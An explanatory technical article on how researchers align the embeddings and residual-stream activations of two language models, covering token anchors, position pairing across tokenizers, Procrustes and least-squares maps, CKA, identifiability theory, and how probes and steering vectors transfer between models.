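# Aligning Input Embeddings and Intermediate Activations Across Language Models

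## Two ways to match the internal representations of two language models

A language model converts text into vectors (lists of numbers, usually a few thousand long), transforms them through a stack of layers, and uses the result to predict the next piece of text. Researchers call the vectors inside the model its representations. Two separately trained models do not share a coordinate system, so the seventeenth number in one model's vectors has no relation to the seventeenth in the other's, and the vectors may not even have the same length. Even so, words that lie close together in one model often lie close together in the other. Representation alignment is the attempt to measure this similarity and, where there is enough of it, to fit a map from one model's vector space to the other's. The technique comes from earlier work on translating word vectors between human languages.

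Researchers build tools for individual language models, such as a detector for some property of the text or a direction that changes the model's behaviour, and ordinarily have to rebuild them for each new model. A good enough map between two models' internal representations would let them reuse the tools they already have. There are two common procedures for fitting such a map. Procedure A matches the vectors that each model stores for the entries of its vocabulary. Procedure B matches the vectors that both models compute while they process the same text. Both produce a matrix that links the two models, and papers call both "alignment", but they use different data and may give different results for the same pair of models.

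### One word on its way through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Before the model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are strings from a fixed vocabulary. The ten tokenizers compared in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) have vocabularies of between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens. Common words usually have their own tokens, and rarer words are split into pieces. In an example from *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025), one tokenizer splits "formula" into "for", "m" and "ula", and another splits it into "form" and "ula". In both cases, the first piece includes the space before the word.

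Each token has a row in the input embedding matrix, a table with one row per vocabulary entry, and that row is the token's starting vector. It is a static vector: "ula" starts from the same numbers in "baby formula" and in "algebraic formula". The layers then act on it. Each layer computes an output from the current vectors and adds it to them,

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + Fᵢ(hᵢ),

where hᵢ is the vector at one token position before layer i and Fᵢ is what the layer computes. The running vector is the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and position is an activation. Because Fᵢ also draws on the earlier positions in the text, the activations at "ula" soon differ between the baby's formula and the algebraist's.

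After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with each vector in a second table, the unembedding matrix, which also has one vector per token. Each dot product is the corresponding token's score as the next token.

Some models use the same table for input and output, so their embeddings are called tied, while models that learn two separate tables have untied embeddings. Tying saves parameters, and it saves the largest share in small models. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, report that the two tables hold over 73% of all parameters in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and about 9% in the 2.8-billion one. GPT-2 and Gemma have tied embeddings, while OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Pythia have untied embeddings at every size. In other families, it depends on the model's size. Qwen3 models are tied up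 to 4 billion parameters and untied from 8 billion. For Llama 3, *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists the small Llama-3.2 models as tied, and Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, note that the 8B and 70B models are untied. Even a comparison within one family can therefore pair a tied model with an untied one, so any result about "the embeddings" has to specify which matrix it concerns.

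The instruments that one would like to move work on activations. A probe is a simple classifier, usually a direction w and a threshold: if the dot product of w with the activation exceeds the threshold, the probe reports that the property is present. A steering vector v goes the other way. The experimenter adds it to the residual stream, multiplied by a strength α,

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + Fᵢ(hᵢ) + αv,

and the model's output changes. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, for instance, take the mean activation on tokens of some other language, subtract the mean on English tokens, and use the difference to switch the language of the reply. Both instruments are written in the coordinates of one layer of one model, and since a probe reads and a steering vector writes, they transform differently under a map that stretches the space.

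### Procedure A: the stored vectors of shared tokens

1. Bring both vocabularies into one notation.
2. Keep the strings that occur in both. These are the anchors.
3. Look up each anchor's row in the same kind of matrix in both models, input with input or output with output.
4. Fit a map on most of the anchors and test it on the rest.

The first step requires care because tokenizers mark word boundaries in different ways. The raw strings "▁house" and "Ġhouse" look distinct, although both mean "house" with a space before it. *TokSuite* (2025) accounts for such markers and then compares the underlying bytes. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) reduces "▁house", "Ġhouse" and "##house" to "house", and reports that most tokenizer families then overlap substantially, often by more than 60%, while the first BERT models overlap by less than 16%. That reduction is somewhat lenient, since "##" marks a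 piece inside a word and the other two mark the beginning of one.

The percentage of overlap also depends on the denominator. A common measure is Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared tokens by the number of distinct tokens in the two vocabularies combined. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens contained entirely in one of 200,000 scores only 0.16, although all its tokens can serve as anchors. Scores are higher when two vocabularies derive from the same earlier one. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* points out that OLMo 2 and Llama 3 both build on the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

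Models in a single family that share a tokenizer have many anchors, and Lee and colleagues fit their maps on 100,000 unembedding rows. Models from different families have fewer. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, started from the 40,000 most frequent English words and kept the 13,369 that are lower-case dictionary words of more than three letters and single tokens in all five of their tokenizers. They also put words with a common stem on the same side of the split between fitting and testing, so that a map fitted on "elephants" would not be tested on "elephant".

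*Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) represents each token that only the donor model has as a weighted sum of a few anchors (for example, 8, 32 or 64) in the donor's space. It then applies the same weights to the same anchors in the other model to get the token's new vector there. This variant needs no single global map, and because only the weights are transferred, the two models can have different widths.

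### Procedure B: activations on the same text

1. Run both models on the same texts.
2. Choose a layer in each.
3. Pair the token positions of one model with those of the other.
4. Fit a map on the paired activations and test it on other texts.

Models differ in their number of layers, so researchers often match layers by relative depth, which is a layer's position as a share of the total. For example, they match layer 14 of a 28-layer model with layer 16 of a 32-layer model. Chen and colleagues instead take a layer in one model and search the other for the layer with the highest SVCCA, a correlation score between the main directions of two sets of activations.

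The third step is trivial if the models share a tokenizer. If they don't, the usual solution is to locate where each token ends by counting characters. In the earlier example, " formula", the first tokenizer's tokens end after 4, 5 and 8 characters, counting the space, and the second's end after 5 and 8.

*Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) pairs each token of one model with the token of the other that ends at the same character or, if there is none, with the next one to end. If the first model splits "formula" into "for", "m" and "ula", and the second splits it into "form" and "ula", then "for" and "m" are both paired with "form", and "ula" is paired with "ula". Every token of the first model gets a partner, but the first pair is mismatched because the second model has already processed an "m" that the first has not. The mismatch is larger for some other words. In an example from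 *FedMKT* (2024), LLaMA 2 splits "utilize" into "util" and "ize", while BLOOM has a single token for it. "Util" would be paired with "utilize", even though the text LLaMA 2 has processed by then could still continue as "utility".

A stricter rule keeps only the positions where tokens from both models end at the same character. *CSD* (2026) finds these with two pointers. It takes one token from each side, compares where they end, extends the side that ends earlier, and repeats until both end at the same character. For " formula" this yields one chunk that pairs two tokens ("for" + "m") with one ("form"), and another that pairs one token with one. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) does much the same for four models at once, but compares decoded text instead of character counts, and takes each model's activation at the last token of the chunk. This is the cleanest of these pairings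 because each position in these models has access only to its own token and the text before it, so at a shared end both models have processed exactly the same characters. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) also uses the shared boundaries but pools the activations of all tokens in the chunk, including positions where a model had processed only part of it.

Shared ends always exist, because both tokenizations finish where the text finishes. In the worst case the whole text is one chunk.

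### Fitting the map and scoring the likeness

From here on, both procedures use the same mathematics. They stack the vectors of model A as the rows of a matrix X and those of model B as the rows of a matrix Y, with row k of each belonging to the same anchor or the same pair of positions. Both matrices have n rows, and the number of columns in each equals the width of its model. The procedures then subtract each column's mean from its entries.

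Least squares looks for the matrix W that makes XW as close as possible to Y, in the sense of the smallest sum of squared differences. The solution is

W = X†Y,

where X† is the pseudoinverse, equal to (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ when XᵀX has an inverse. W may rotate, stretch, squash and shear. To use the map on vectors that still contain their means, add the offset b = ȳ − x̄W, with x̄ and ȳ the two means, which makes the map affine.

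Ridge regression adds a penalty on large entries of W:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY.

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. It keeps the solution stable when some directions in X hardly vary.

The Procrustes map allows no stretching at all. Take the singular value decomposition XᵀY = USVᵀ, which splits the matrix into two orthogonal factors and a diagonal one, and drop the diagonal:

Q = UVᵀ.

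*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) presents this solution alongside the least-squares one for networks of equal width. In that case, Q is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, and preserves all lengths and angles. If the widths differ, Murphy and Brostow use the short form of the decomposition, and the map projects onto the subspace the two sets share, then rotates within it.

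Linear CKA, or centered kernel alignment, gives a score without any map. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for neural networks:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The formula is equivalent to listing, for each model, the dot products between all pairs of items and then comparing the two lists. The score is 1 if the two sets differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale. With few items, unrelated sets also score above 0, and Murphy and Brostow therefore use a debiased version whose expected value for independent sets is 0.

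Suppose, as a small example, that both models have vectors of two numbers. The example omits centring because two points minus their mean lie on a single line and would not determine a map of the plane. Model A stores "cat" as (2, 0) and "bus" as (0, 1). Model B stores "cat" as (0, 2) and "bus" as (−1, 0). Then XᵀY has the rows (0, 4) and (−1, 0). Its singular value decomposition has U equal to the identity and singular values 4 and 1, and Q has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Q maps any vector (x, y) to (−y, x), a quarter turn to the left. Model A stores a third token, "dog", which was not used in the fit, as (2, 1), so the map predicts (−1, 2) in model B. If model B's own vector for "dog" is (−1.1, 1.9), its cosine with the prediction is 0.998, so the rotation also works well for this new token.

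If model B instead stores "bus" as (−3, 0), three times as far from the origin, the Procrustes map is still the same quarter turn and now misses "bus" by 2. The least-squares map W fits both anchors exactly because it can stretch as well as rotate. It predicts (−3, 2) for "dog", while the rotation predicts (−1, 2). CKA, again computed without centring, falls from 1 to 0.62. The perfect fit is not evidence for the least-squares map, because in two dimensions a linear map can fit any two target vectors as long as the two source vectors don't lie on the same line through the origin. Choosing between the two predictions requires comparing them with model B's actual vector for "dog".

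Real models have the same problem at a larger scale. Qwen2.5-7B has vectors of 3,584 numbers, so a linear map from 3,000 linearly independent anchor vectors could fit any target vectors perfectly. Kornblith and colleagues prove a corresponding result for similarity scores. Any score that is unchanged by invertible linear maps gives the same value for all full-rank representations once their width reaches the number of items. This is the main reason to test on held-out items, and one reason to try a rotation first.

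### What each procedure samples

Procedure A yields one pair per shared token. "Bank" has one row, whether the text is about rivers or money. The vocabularies are fixed, so nobody can collect more pairs, and the anchors are a selected group, limited to strings in both vocabularies. Some rows are also close to noise. Lee and colleagues suspect that certain tokens hardly occurred in the training data and still have roughly their initial random values. However, the procedure needs no prompts, and two teams with the same weights and the same list of strings will get the same X and Y.

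The number of pairs in Procedure B is limited only by the amount of text. From 4,000 questions of the MMLU exam benchmark, Gorbett and Jana obtained about 1.55 million pairs for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, over a hundred times the 13,369 words above. These pairs are far from independent, because neighbouring positions share most of their context and the same few hundred common tokens recur. A test should therefore hold out whole texts. The result also depends on which texts, positions and layers the experimenter chose. For example, a map fitted on exam questions describes the region of activation space that exam questions reach.

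The two procedures can be combined. For one comparison, Murphy and Brostow collect many snippets that end in a given word and average the activations at the last token. This gives one vector per word, as in procedure A, but the vector can come from any layer, and the averaging removes most of the influence of context.

### Three meanings of "the models converge"

The phrase covers three claims, and each needs its own test.

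The weakest kind of match is **similar geometry**, where items that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. CKA and comparisons of nearest neighbours both test this. What counts as similar depends on which differences the score ignores. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists six groups of transformations that researchers have treated as making no real difference, ranging from reordering the coordinates to any affine map. The main dispute is over whether a score should ignore stretching. One side argues that it should, because the next layer could easily undo the stretching. Kornblith and colleagues reply that training by gradient descent is sensitive to stretching, and that the directions along which activations vary most tend to recur from one training run to the next, so a score that ignores scale discards real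 information. Their argument is the better one for comparing trained models. However, a score that is sensitive to stretching, such as CKA, can be below 1 even when a linear map matches the two models perfectly, as in the stretched example.

The second claim is that **a map holds on unseen items**. To test it, researchers fit W or Q on some anchors or texts and measure the error or cosine on others. The error on the fitted items is not enough to support this claim, and neither are some numbers that papers report as residuals. Gorbett and Jana report a ridge residual of about 10⁻¹² for every pair of layers they tried. No affine map with a few thousand inputs could fit 1.55 million pairs of real activations that closely, so the figure most likely measures how exactly the software solved the ridge equations, not how close the mapped vectors came to their targets.

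The third claim is that **a map preserves what the model does**. The standard test is stitching, which runs model A up to some layer, applies the map, and feeds the result into the remaining layers of model B. If B still performs its task, the mapped activations contain the information B needs in a form it can use. Moving a probe or steering vector between the models and checking whether it still works tests the same claim for one direction in activation space at a time.

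Csiszárik and colleagues used image classifiers to show that a stitched network's performance, its CKA and the quality of the linear fit don't always rise and fall together. They took pairs of networks with the same architecture but different random starting values and fitted the connecting map in two ways, by least squares on the activations alone and by training it to reduce the stitched network's errors. On ResNet-20, a standard small classifier, the trained map brought the stitched network to nearly full accuracy, while least squares did fairly well at some layers and very badly at others. In a smaller network, they started from the least-squares map and trained it further. Performance rose, but CKA and the quality of the linear fit both fell. They also stitched a network to itself and trained the connection to lower its CKA without losing accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7, compared with about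 0.9 for ordinary stitched pairs, and accuracy hardly changed.

The reverse failure can be shown without an experiment. Randomly rotating a layer's activations leaves their CKA with the originals at exactly 1, but the layers above learned to work in the old coordinates, so they receive unusable input. The experiments used convolutional image networks, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to language models, but the logic does. Least squares weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, and the output may depend on a direction along which they vary little.

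Stitching also depends on direction, whereas CKA gives a single number for each pair of representations. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) point out in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* that one representation may work in place of another even when the reverse swap fails.

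## What theory predicts about linear maps between models

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that if two networks from a certain family make exactly the same predictions, their last-layer representations are related by a linear map, even if their weights differ. The family includes GPT-2, GPT-3 and ordinary image classifiers. The proof comes from identifiability theory, the part of statistics that studies how much of a model's interior can be determined from its outputs.

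### From equal predictions to a matrix

Write h(x) for the last hidden state after a text x, and u(y) for token y's row in the unembedding matrix. The model converts their dot products into probabilities with the softmax function,

p(y | x) = exp(h(x)·u(y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the same exponentials over the whole vocabulary. Choose any token y₀ as a reference and compare the others with it. Z(x) cancels, which leaves

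log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = h(x)·d(y), with d(y) = u(y) − u(y₀).

Let models A and B have the same vocabulary and the same width m, and let them give every next token the same probability after every text. The left-hand side is then the same number in both models, so

h_A(x)·d_A(y) = h_B(x)·d_B(y).

There is one such equation for each token y. Take m tokens and stack their difference vectors as the rows of two square matrices, D_A and D_B. The m equations become D_A h_A(x) = D_B h_B(x), and if both matrices have inverses,

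h_B(x) = P h_A(x), with P = D_B⁻¹D_A.

Nothing in P depends on the text, so one invertible matrix serves for all texts. (Vectors are columns here, so P corresponds to the transpose of the W used for fitting above.) Substituting P back into the earlier equation gives the rule for the other table. As long as the hidden states span the whole space,

d_B(y) = P⁻ᵀ d_A(y),

where P⁻ᵀ is the inverse of the transpose. So hidden states and unembedding vectors follow different rules. Suppose P doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone. A hidden state (3, 1) and a difference vector (1, 1) in model A have the dot product 4. In model B they are (6, 1) and (0.5, 1), and the dot product is again 4. Whatever stretches the states has to shrink the unembedding vectors by the same factor.

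The theorem determines only differences between unembedding vectors. Adding the same vector to every row of the unembedding matrix changes all the scores for a given text by the same amount, which the softmax cancels. Subtracting the mean row before fitting, as in the procedures above, removes this ambiguity.

The diversity condition requires the m difference vectors to be linearly independent, which takes at least m + 1 tokens. The smallest GPT-2 has a width of 768 and about 50,000 tokens, which is more than enough. An image classifier with 512 features and ten classes has too few classes to meet the condition.

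### Different widths and different vocabularies

Most pairs of models that people want to connect differ in width. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to this case and drops the diversity condition. Some parts of a hidden state may never affect a prediction. For example, if the unembedding differences all lie in a plane, the component of h(x) perpendicular to that plane contributes nothing to any dot product. The number of dimensions that do contribute is the model's effective complexity. Two models with the same output distribution must have the same effective complexity, and an invertible linear map connects their hidden states once both are projected onto the contributing subspaces. The remaining components can differ in any way, including nonlinearly.

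Marconato and colleagues consider properties of a text that can be tested by adding a question to it. For example, if "Is the text written in English?" is appended to a text, the model assigns some probability to "yes" and some to "no". The property is linearly readable if a linear function of the hidden state for the text alone, followed by a softmax, gives the same relative probabilities. They prove that, under suitable conditions, such a property is linearly readable either in all models with a given output distribution or in none of them. The main condition is that the property must lie in the contributing part of the hidden state. If a probe reads something that has no influence on the next token, the result therefore doesn't guarantee that the same thing is linearly readable in another model, even one with identical predictions.

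No theorem covers models with different vocabularies. Marconato and colleagues only hypothesize that a version of their result holds for the shared tokens, under suitable conditions on the probabilities. Some conditions are necessary because two models can assign the same probability to every continuation as a string of characters and still assign different probabilities to a shared token. For example, "utilize" is two tokens in LLaMA 2 and one in BLOOM, so LLaMA 2 would put the probability of "utilize" on the token "util", while BLOOM would put it on "utilize". If BLOOM also has a token "util", its probability would differ between the two models. The derivation starts from equal log ratios, so it would fail at its first step.

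### Nearly equal predictions

The theorem assumes that two models have equal output distributions, which real models never have exactly. Gorbett and Jana, who cite the theorem as the basis for their affine maps, write that the guarantee holds only when architectures, objectives and data distributions match. This is slightly inaccurate, because matching the training setup is at most a way to make the output distributions equal, and it may not do so even with unlimited data. Marconato and colleagues point out that a fixed width limits which distributions a model can represent, and that a softmax gives some probability to every string, including the many that have zero probability in real text.

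Nearly equal predictions do not, in general, imply a nearly linear relation between two models' hidden states. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) constructs pairs of models whose predictions have an arbitrarily small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence but whose hidden states are not linearly related. The KL divergence is the average log ratio between two models' probabilities, weighted by the probabilities of the first, and is closely tied to the loss that language models minimise in training.

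In the construction, each hidden state is closest in direction to the unembedding vector of the correct token. The second model uses the same unembedding vectors but assigns them to different tokens, and its hidden states are rearranged to match. Both models still predict the correct token for each text, but tokens that are close together in the first model may be far apart in the second. Lengthening all the unembedding vectors brings the top token's probability closer to 1. As their length increases from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the two models falls from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between their hidden states, which would be 1 for a perfect linear relation, never exceeds 0.001.

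The reason is that the proof uses the log ratios of all tokens equally, including those with a probability of one in a million, while KL divergence weights each token by its probability. Two models can therefore rank the implausible tokens in completely different orders with almost no effect on the KL divergence between them.

This shows that such pairs exist, but not whether training produces them. In one example, Nielsen and colleagues trained the same image-classification network twice on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one run, and between automobiles and horses in the other. The test losses were nearly the same, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation between the runs was only 0.55. The example is weak evidence about language models, which have thousands of dimensions. The hidden states here had just two, so each cluster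 could have only two neighbours, and the KL divergence between the runs was about 1.1, which is not small.

They also define a stricter distance that does guarantee similarity. Roughly, it measures how much the gap between the two models' rescaled log probabilities varies, taking the worst case over tokens and texts. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2mε, where 0 is a perfect match. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2m), which is about 0.00014 for a width m of 3,584. The two CIFAR-10 runs needed a distance below 0.25, but theirs was about 1.55. The bound therefore links predictions to representations, but it is far too loose to guarantee similar representations for any actual pair of language models.

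In experiments, larger networks come closer to the ideal. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks with layers of 16 to 256 units on a small artificial classification task, using twenty random seeds for each size. Both their distance measure and the dissimilarity of the representations fell as the layers widened. Roeder and colleagues found the same trend with an image model as they increased the training data or raised the number of hidden units from 64 to 8,192. Language models have not reached that ideal yet. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) fitted maps between two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M. The best rotation with rescaling left an average error of 0.150, as a share of the diameter of the representation space, and the best linear map left 0.131. Both copies used the same training recipe, so pairs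 from different families would presumably have larger errors.

### Why the basis of the residual stream is arbitrary

The theorem treats everything before the last hidden state as a single unknown function of the text, so it has no term for the middle layers. Activations in those layers can look different between models partly because the coordinates a network uses are to some extent arbitrary.

Each transformer layer reads the residual stream through a matrix R and writes to it through a matrix O. If the model has no normalization, any invertible matrix M can transform the stream without changing the output. Each input embedding e becomes Me, each R becomes RM⁻¹, each O becomes MO, and each unembedding vector u becomes M⁻ᵀu. Every activation h in the stream is then Mh, and every layer computes what it did before. All layers have to use the same M because their outputs add up in one stream.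 Angles and lengths in the stream would then be arbitrary, since a different M can change them without changing the model's behaviour.

Current models do normalize. Before a layer reads the residual stream, RMSNorm divides the vector by its root-mean-square size:

n(h) = √m · h / ‖h‖.

Normalization usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, which can be merged into the matrix that follows. Murphy and Brostow argue that normalization removes most of the freedom to change basis. For a change of basis M to leave the model's output unchanged, some fixed matrix L would have to satisfy n(Mh) = L n(h) for every h, so that the next matrix could undo L. They show that this requires M = cQ, where Q is a rotation (possibly with a reflection) and c is a number.

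The doubling matrix from before illustrates this. With M = diag(2, 1), the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) keep their directions, and normalization removes the change in length, so L would have to be the identity. But M sends (1, 1) to (2, 1), which normalizes to about (1.26, 0.63), while (1, 1) normalizes to (1, 1), so no single L fits all three vectors. A rotation avoids this problem because it preserves lengths. LayerNorm, the older variant, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so it additionally allows a shift that is the same in every coordinate.

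The argument applies only to rewritings of one model, all of which compute the same function in the same way at every layer. A separately trained model isn't such a rewriting, so the argument doesn't imply that two trained models differ by a rotation. Normalization gives each model definite angles between its vectors, which makes it meaningful to compare angles between models, but it doesn't make them equal. Murphy and Brostow note that normalization constrains one model at a time. They also tested indirectly whether it explains why rotations work between models, by replacing LayerNorm in a small vision transformer with a function that squashes each coordinate separately. The rotation kept the same share of the best linear map's performance, so normalization is probably not the explanation.

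The exact condition is that the dot products between centred vectors in one model are proportional to those in the other, which is equivalent to linear CKA being 1. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that this condition holds approximately because models trained on the same world learn the same relations among concepts. Their conjecture concerns data and training, and does not follow from any theorem about architecture.

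Together, the two arguments imply that the map is a rotation in one case. Suppose two models of equal width have exactly the same output distribution and apply RMSNorm just before the unembedding matrix, with the gains merged into that matrix. All their final states then have length √m. By the identifiability theorem, a matrix P maps one model's final states to the other's. P therefore preserves their lengths, and if the states are a rich enough set of vectors, it must be a rotation. If the gains stay in the hidden states, as they do when one reads out the normalized final vectors directly, the map can also include stretching. Trained models agree only approximately, so this result is an ideal case.

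### Middle layers under an extra assumption

Nielsen and colleagues described identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem in 2025. Nelson and colleagues have since given a conditional answer. Split a network at some layer into an earlier part f, which produces the activations, and a later part g, which turns them into outputs. Assume that all optimally trained copies of the network produce the same outputs, and that g changes no local distance by more than a factor of 1 + L in either direction. Two inputs that are a certain distance apart in the output must then be about that far apart in the activations of every copy. Sets of points with the same distances differ only by a rotation, a reflection and a shift. The activations of two copies therefore match up to such a rigid map, with an error of at most

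ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ,

where c and Δ are constants that do not depend on the model.

If g preserves distances exactly, L is 0 and so is the error. The guarantee weakens quickly as L grows, with the square root already at 0.46 when L = 0.1 and at 1.73 when L = 1. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test in practice, but they cite work in which common regularization methods push networks towards preserving distances. As far as these papers show, nobody has measured an L small enough to make the bound useful for a large language model. There is also reason to expect language models to violate the condition, because their later layers have to discard distinctions that make no difference to the next token, which shrinks distances.

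### How steering vectors and probes move

Suppose now that an affine map does connect two layers well enough to use:

h_B = P h_A + b.

Adding a steering vector αv in model A changes the mapped activation to

P(h_A + αv) + b = (P h_A + b) + αPv.

Model B's activations already include the offset b, so the vector to add to them is Pv, without b. Adding b as well would shift them by the difference between the two models' average positions, which is unrelated to the behaviour one wants to change.

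To get the same reading from a probe w in model B, solve the map for h_A and substitute:

w·h_A = w·P⁻¹(h_B − b) = (P⁻ᵀw)·h_B − (P⁻ᵀw)·b.

The direction becomes P⁻ᵀw, and the offset raises the threshold by (P⁻ᵀw)·b. Unembedding vectors followed this rule in the theorem because they also read from the stream.

Suppose again that P = diag(2, 1), with no offset, and that the steering vector v and the probe w are both (1, 1) in model A. In model B, the steering vector becomes (2, 1) and the probe becomes (0.5, 1). The cosine between them is 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. Transforming the probe as if it were a steering vector can reverse its classification. For the activation (1, −2) in model A, the probe's output is −1. The activation becomes (2, −2) in model B, where the correct probe also gives −1. The incorrectly transformed probe, (2, 1), gives 2 × 2 − 2 = 2, which is a false positive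 at a threshold of zero.

| | Model A | Model B | If P = diag(2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | h | Ph + b | (1, −2) → (2, −2) |
| Steering vector | v | Pv | (1, 1) → (2, 1) |
| Probe direction | w | P⁻ᵀw | (1, 1) → (0.5, 1) |
| Effect of steering on the probe | w·v | w·v | 2 → 2 |

The last row holds whenever P is invertible. Murphy and Brostow note that only such pairings do not depend on the basis, whereas a general linear map can change the angle between two probes or two steering vectors.

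The two rules give some vectors the same direction. In the example, (1, 0) becomes (2, 0) by one rule and (0.5, 0) by the other. The directions match for every vector only if PᵀP is a multiple of the identity, that is, if P is a rotation up to scale. Otherwise, the gap depends on how unevenly P stretches. If its largest stretch is κ times its smallest, the cosine between the two results can fall to 2κ/(κ² + 1), which is 0.8 for κ = 2 and about 0.2 for κ = 10.

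Inverting a fitted P is often a bad idea because it magnifies the directions that P captured worst, and P has no inverse when the models have different widths. It is easier to fit a second map in the opposite direction, h_A ≈ S h_B + c. A probe direction w in model A then becomes Sᵀw in model B. With imperfect data, S is not the inverse of P. For example, if two standardized coordinates have a correlation of 0.8, least squares gives a slope of 0.8 in both directions, while inverting the first slope would give 1.25.

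The same distinction applies to the choice between the two alignment procedures. A map fitted on activations estimates P, while one fitted on unembedding rows estimates P⁻ᵀ. Under a general linear relation, the second map is therefore right for probes but wrong for steering vectors. The choice hardly matters if the relation is close to a rotation, but how close it is in practice has to be measured.

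### What this suggests about depth and the embedding tables

None of these results predicts how similarity changes from layer to layer, so what follows is inference. The guarantee is strongest at the last hidden state and should weaken towards the input, because distortions multiply. If each layer changes distances by up to 5%, five layers can change them by a factor of 1.28 and twenty layers by 2.65, which raises the square root in the bound from 0.79 to 2.46. The bound is only an upper limit on disagreement, so two models can still be very similar in a layer where no theorem guarantees it.

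The early measurements fit this pattern. Roeder and colleagues ran about 2,000 sentences through the four sizes of GPT-2 and used SVCCA to compare the last hidden layer and three earlier ones across the models. The last layers were much more strongly correlated than the earlier ones. However, all four models share a tokenizer, which favours similarity near the output. Gorbett and Jana included pairs of models with different tokenizers and also found usable linear maps only in the last one or two layers.

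For models with different tokenizers, theory suggests two opposing effects. The output constrains a model's final state most, but it constrains each model to predict its own tokens. Somewhat earlier layers may depend less on how the next word is split, and so be more similar across models, though no proof covers them. Only experiments can show which effect is stronger, and the answer may depend on whether they compare geometry or test whether a transplanted activation still works.

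The theorem applies directly to the unembedding matrix but not to the input embedding table. In a tied model the two are the same matrix, so two tied models with the same predictions would also have linearly related input embeddings. Tying also restricts the choice of basis. A change of basis M maps an input vector e to Me and an output vector u to M⁻ᵀu. In a tied model these vectors must stay equal for every token, so M has to be a rotation, leaving aside normalization gains.

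In an untied model, the input table is part of the unknown function that produces h(x). A first layer with enough capacity could map each token's starting vector to any other vector, so the theorem requires only that distinct tokens have distinct starting vectors. Measured agreement between untied input tables is low, but this is compatible with the two models agreeing closely at the output.

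## What the embedding matrices alone show

The first maps of this kind connected human languages. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013) took separately trained English and Spanish word vectors and found that a linear map carried one set onto the other. Xing and colleagues (2015) then restricted the map to a rotation, which improved the alignment significantly, according to Lopardo and colleagues' account of this history. The improvement suggests that much of the stretching in the unrestricted map had only fitted noise. Maps between two language models can be fitted using identical token strings instead of a bilingual dictionary.

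### Agreement between models that share a tokenizer

Lee and colleagues compared the stored vectors within three model families: four sizes of GPT-2, five Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B, and three sizes of Gemma 2. For each family, they sampled 20,000 tokens at random and computed the cosine between every pair of those tokens in each model. They then computed the Pearson correlation between two models' cosines, which is high when the token pairs that are similar in one model are also similar in the other. This method needs no map between the models and works even when their widths differ.

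Most correlations were high, and for Llama 3 models and their instruction-tuned versions they were close to 1, so fine-tuning had hardly changed the relations between tokens. But the input embedding matrices of the untied Llama 3 models (8B, 11B-Vision and 70B) did not correlate well with those of the rest of the family, although their unembedding matrices did. The Gemma 2 models also correlated poorly with one another. Untying cannot explain the Gemma result because, as *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* notes, Gemma models are tied at every size. Lee and colleagues do not explain the result, since Google has published too little about how it trained the Gemma 2 models.

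Each comparison is between models in the same family, which share a tokenizer, so the results don't cover models with different vocabularies. Zhang and Goldstein (2026), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, point out that Meta made the 1B and 3B models of Llama 3.2 by pruning Llama-3.1-8B, so the agreement among these three is partly inherited. The GPT-2 models are better evidence that separate training runs arrive at similar geometry, because OpenAI trained each size separately.

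Lee and colleagues also compared each token's immediate surroundings, using locally linear embedding. For a token with vector eᵢ, they found its 10 nearest neighbours and the weights that best rebuild eᵢ from them,

minimise ‖eᵢ − Σⱼ wᵢⱼeⱼ‖², with Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = 1.

Rotating, rescaling or shifting the whole embedding table leaves the weights unchanged. The cosine between a token's weights in two models measures how similar its neighbourhoods are. If all weights were equal, the cosine would be the share of neighbours in common, so two models that agreed on 7 of a token's 10 neighbours would score 0.7.

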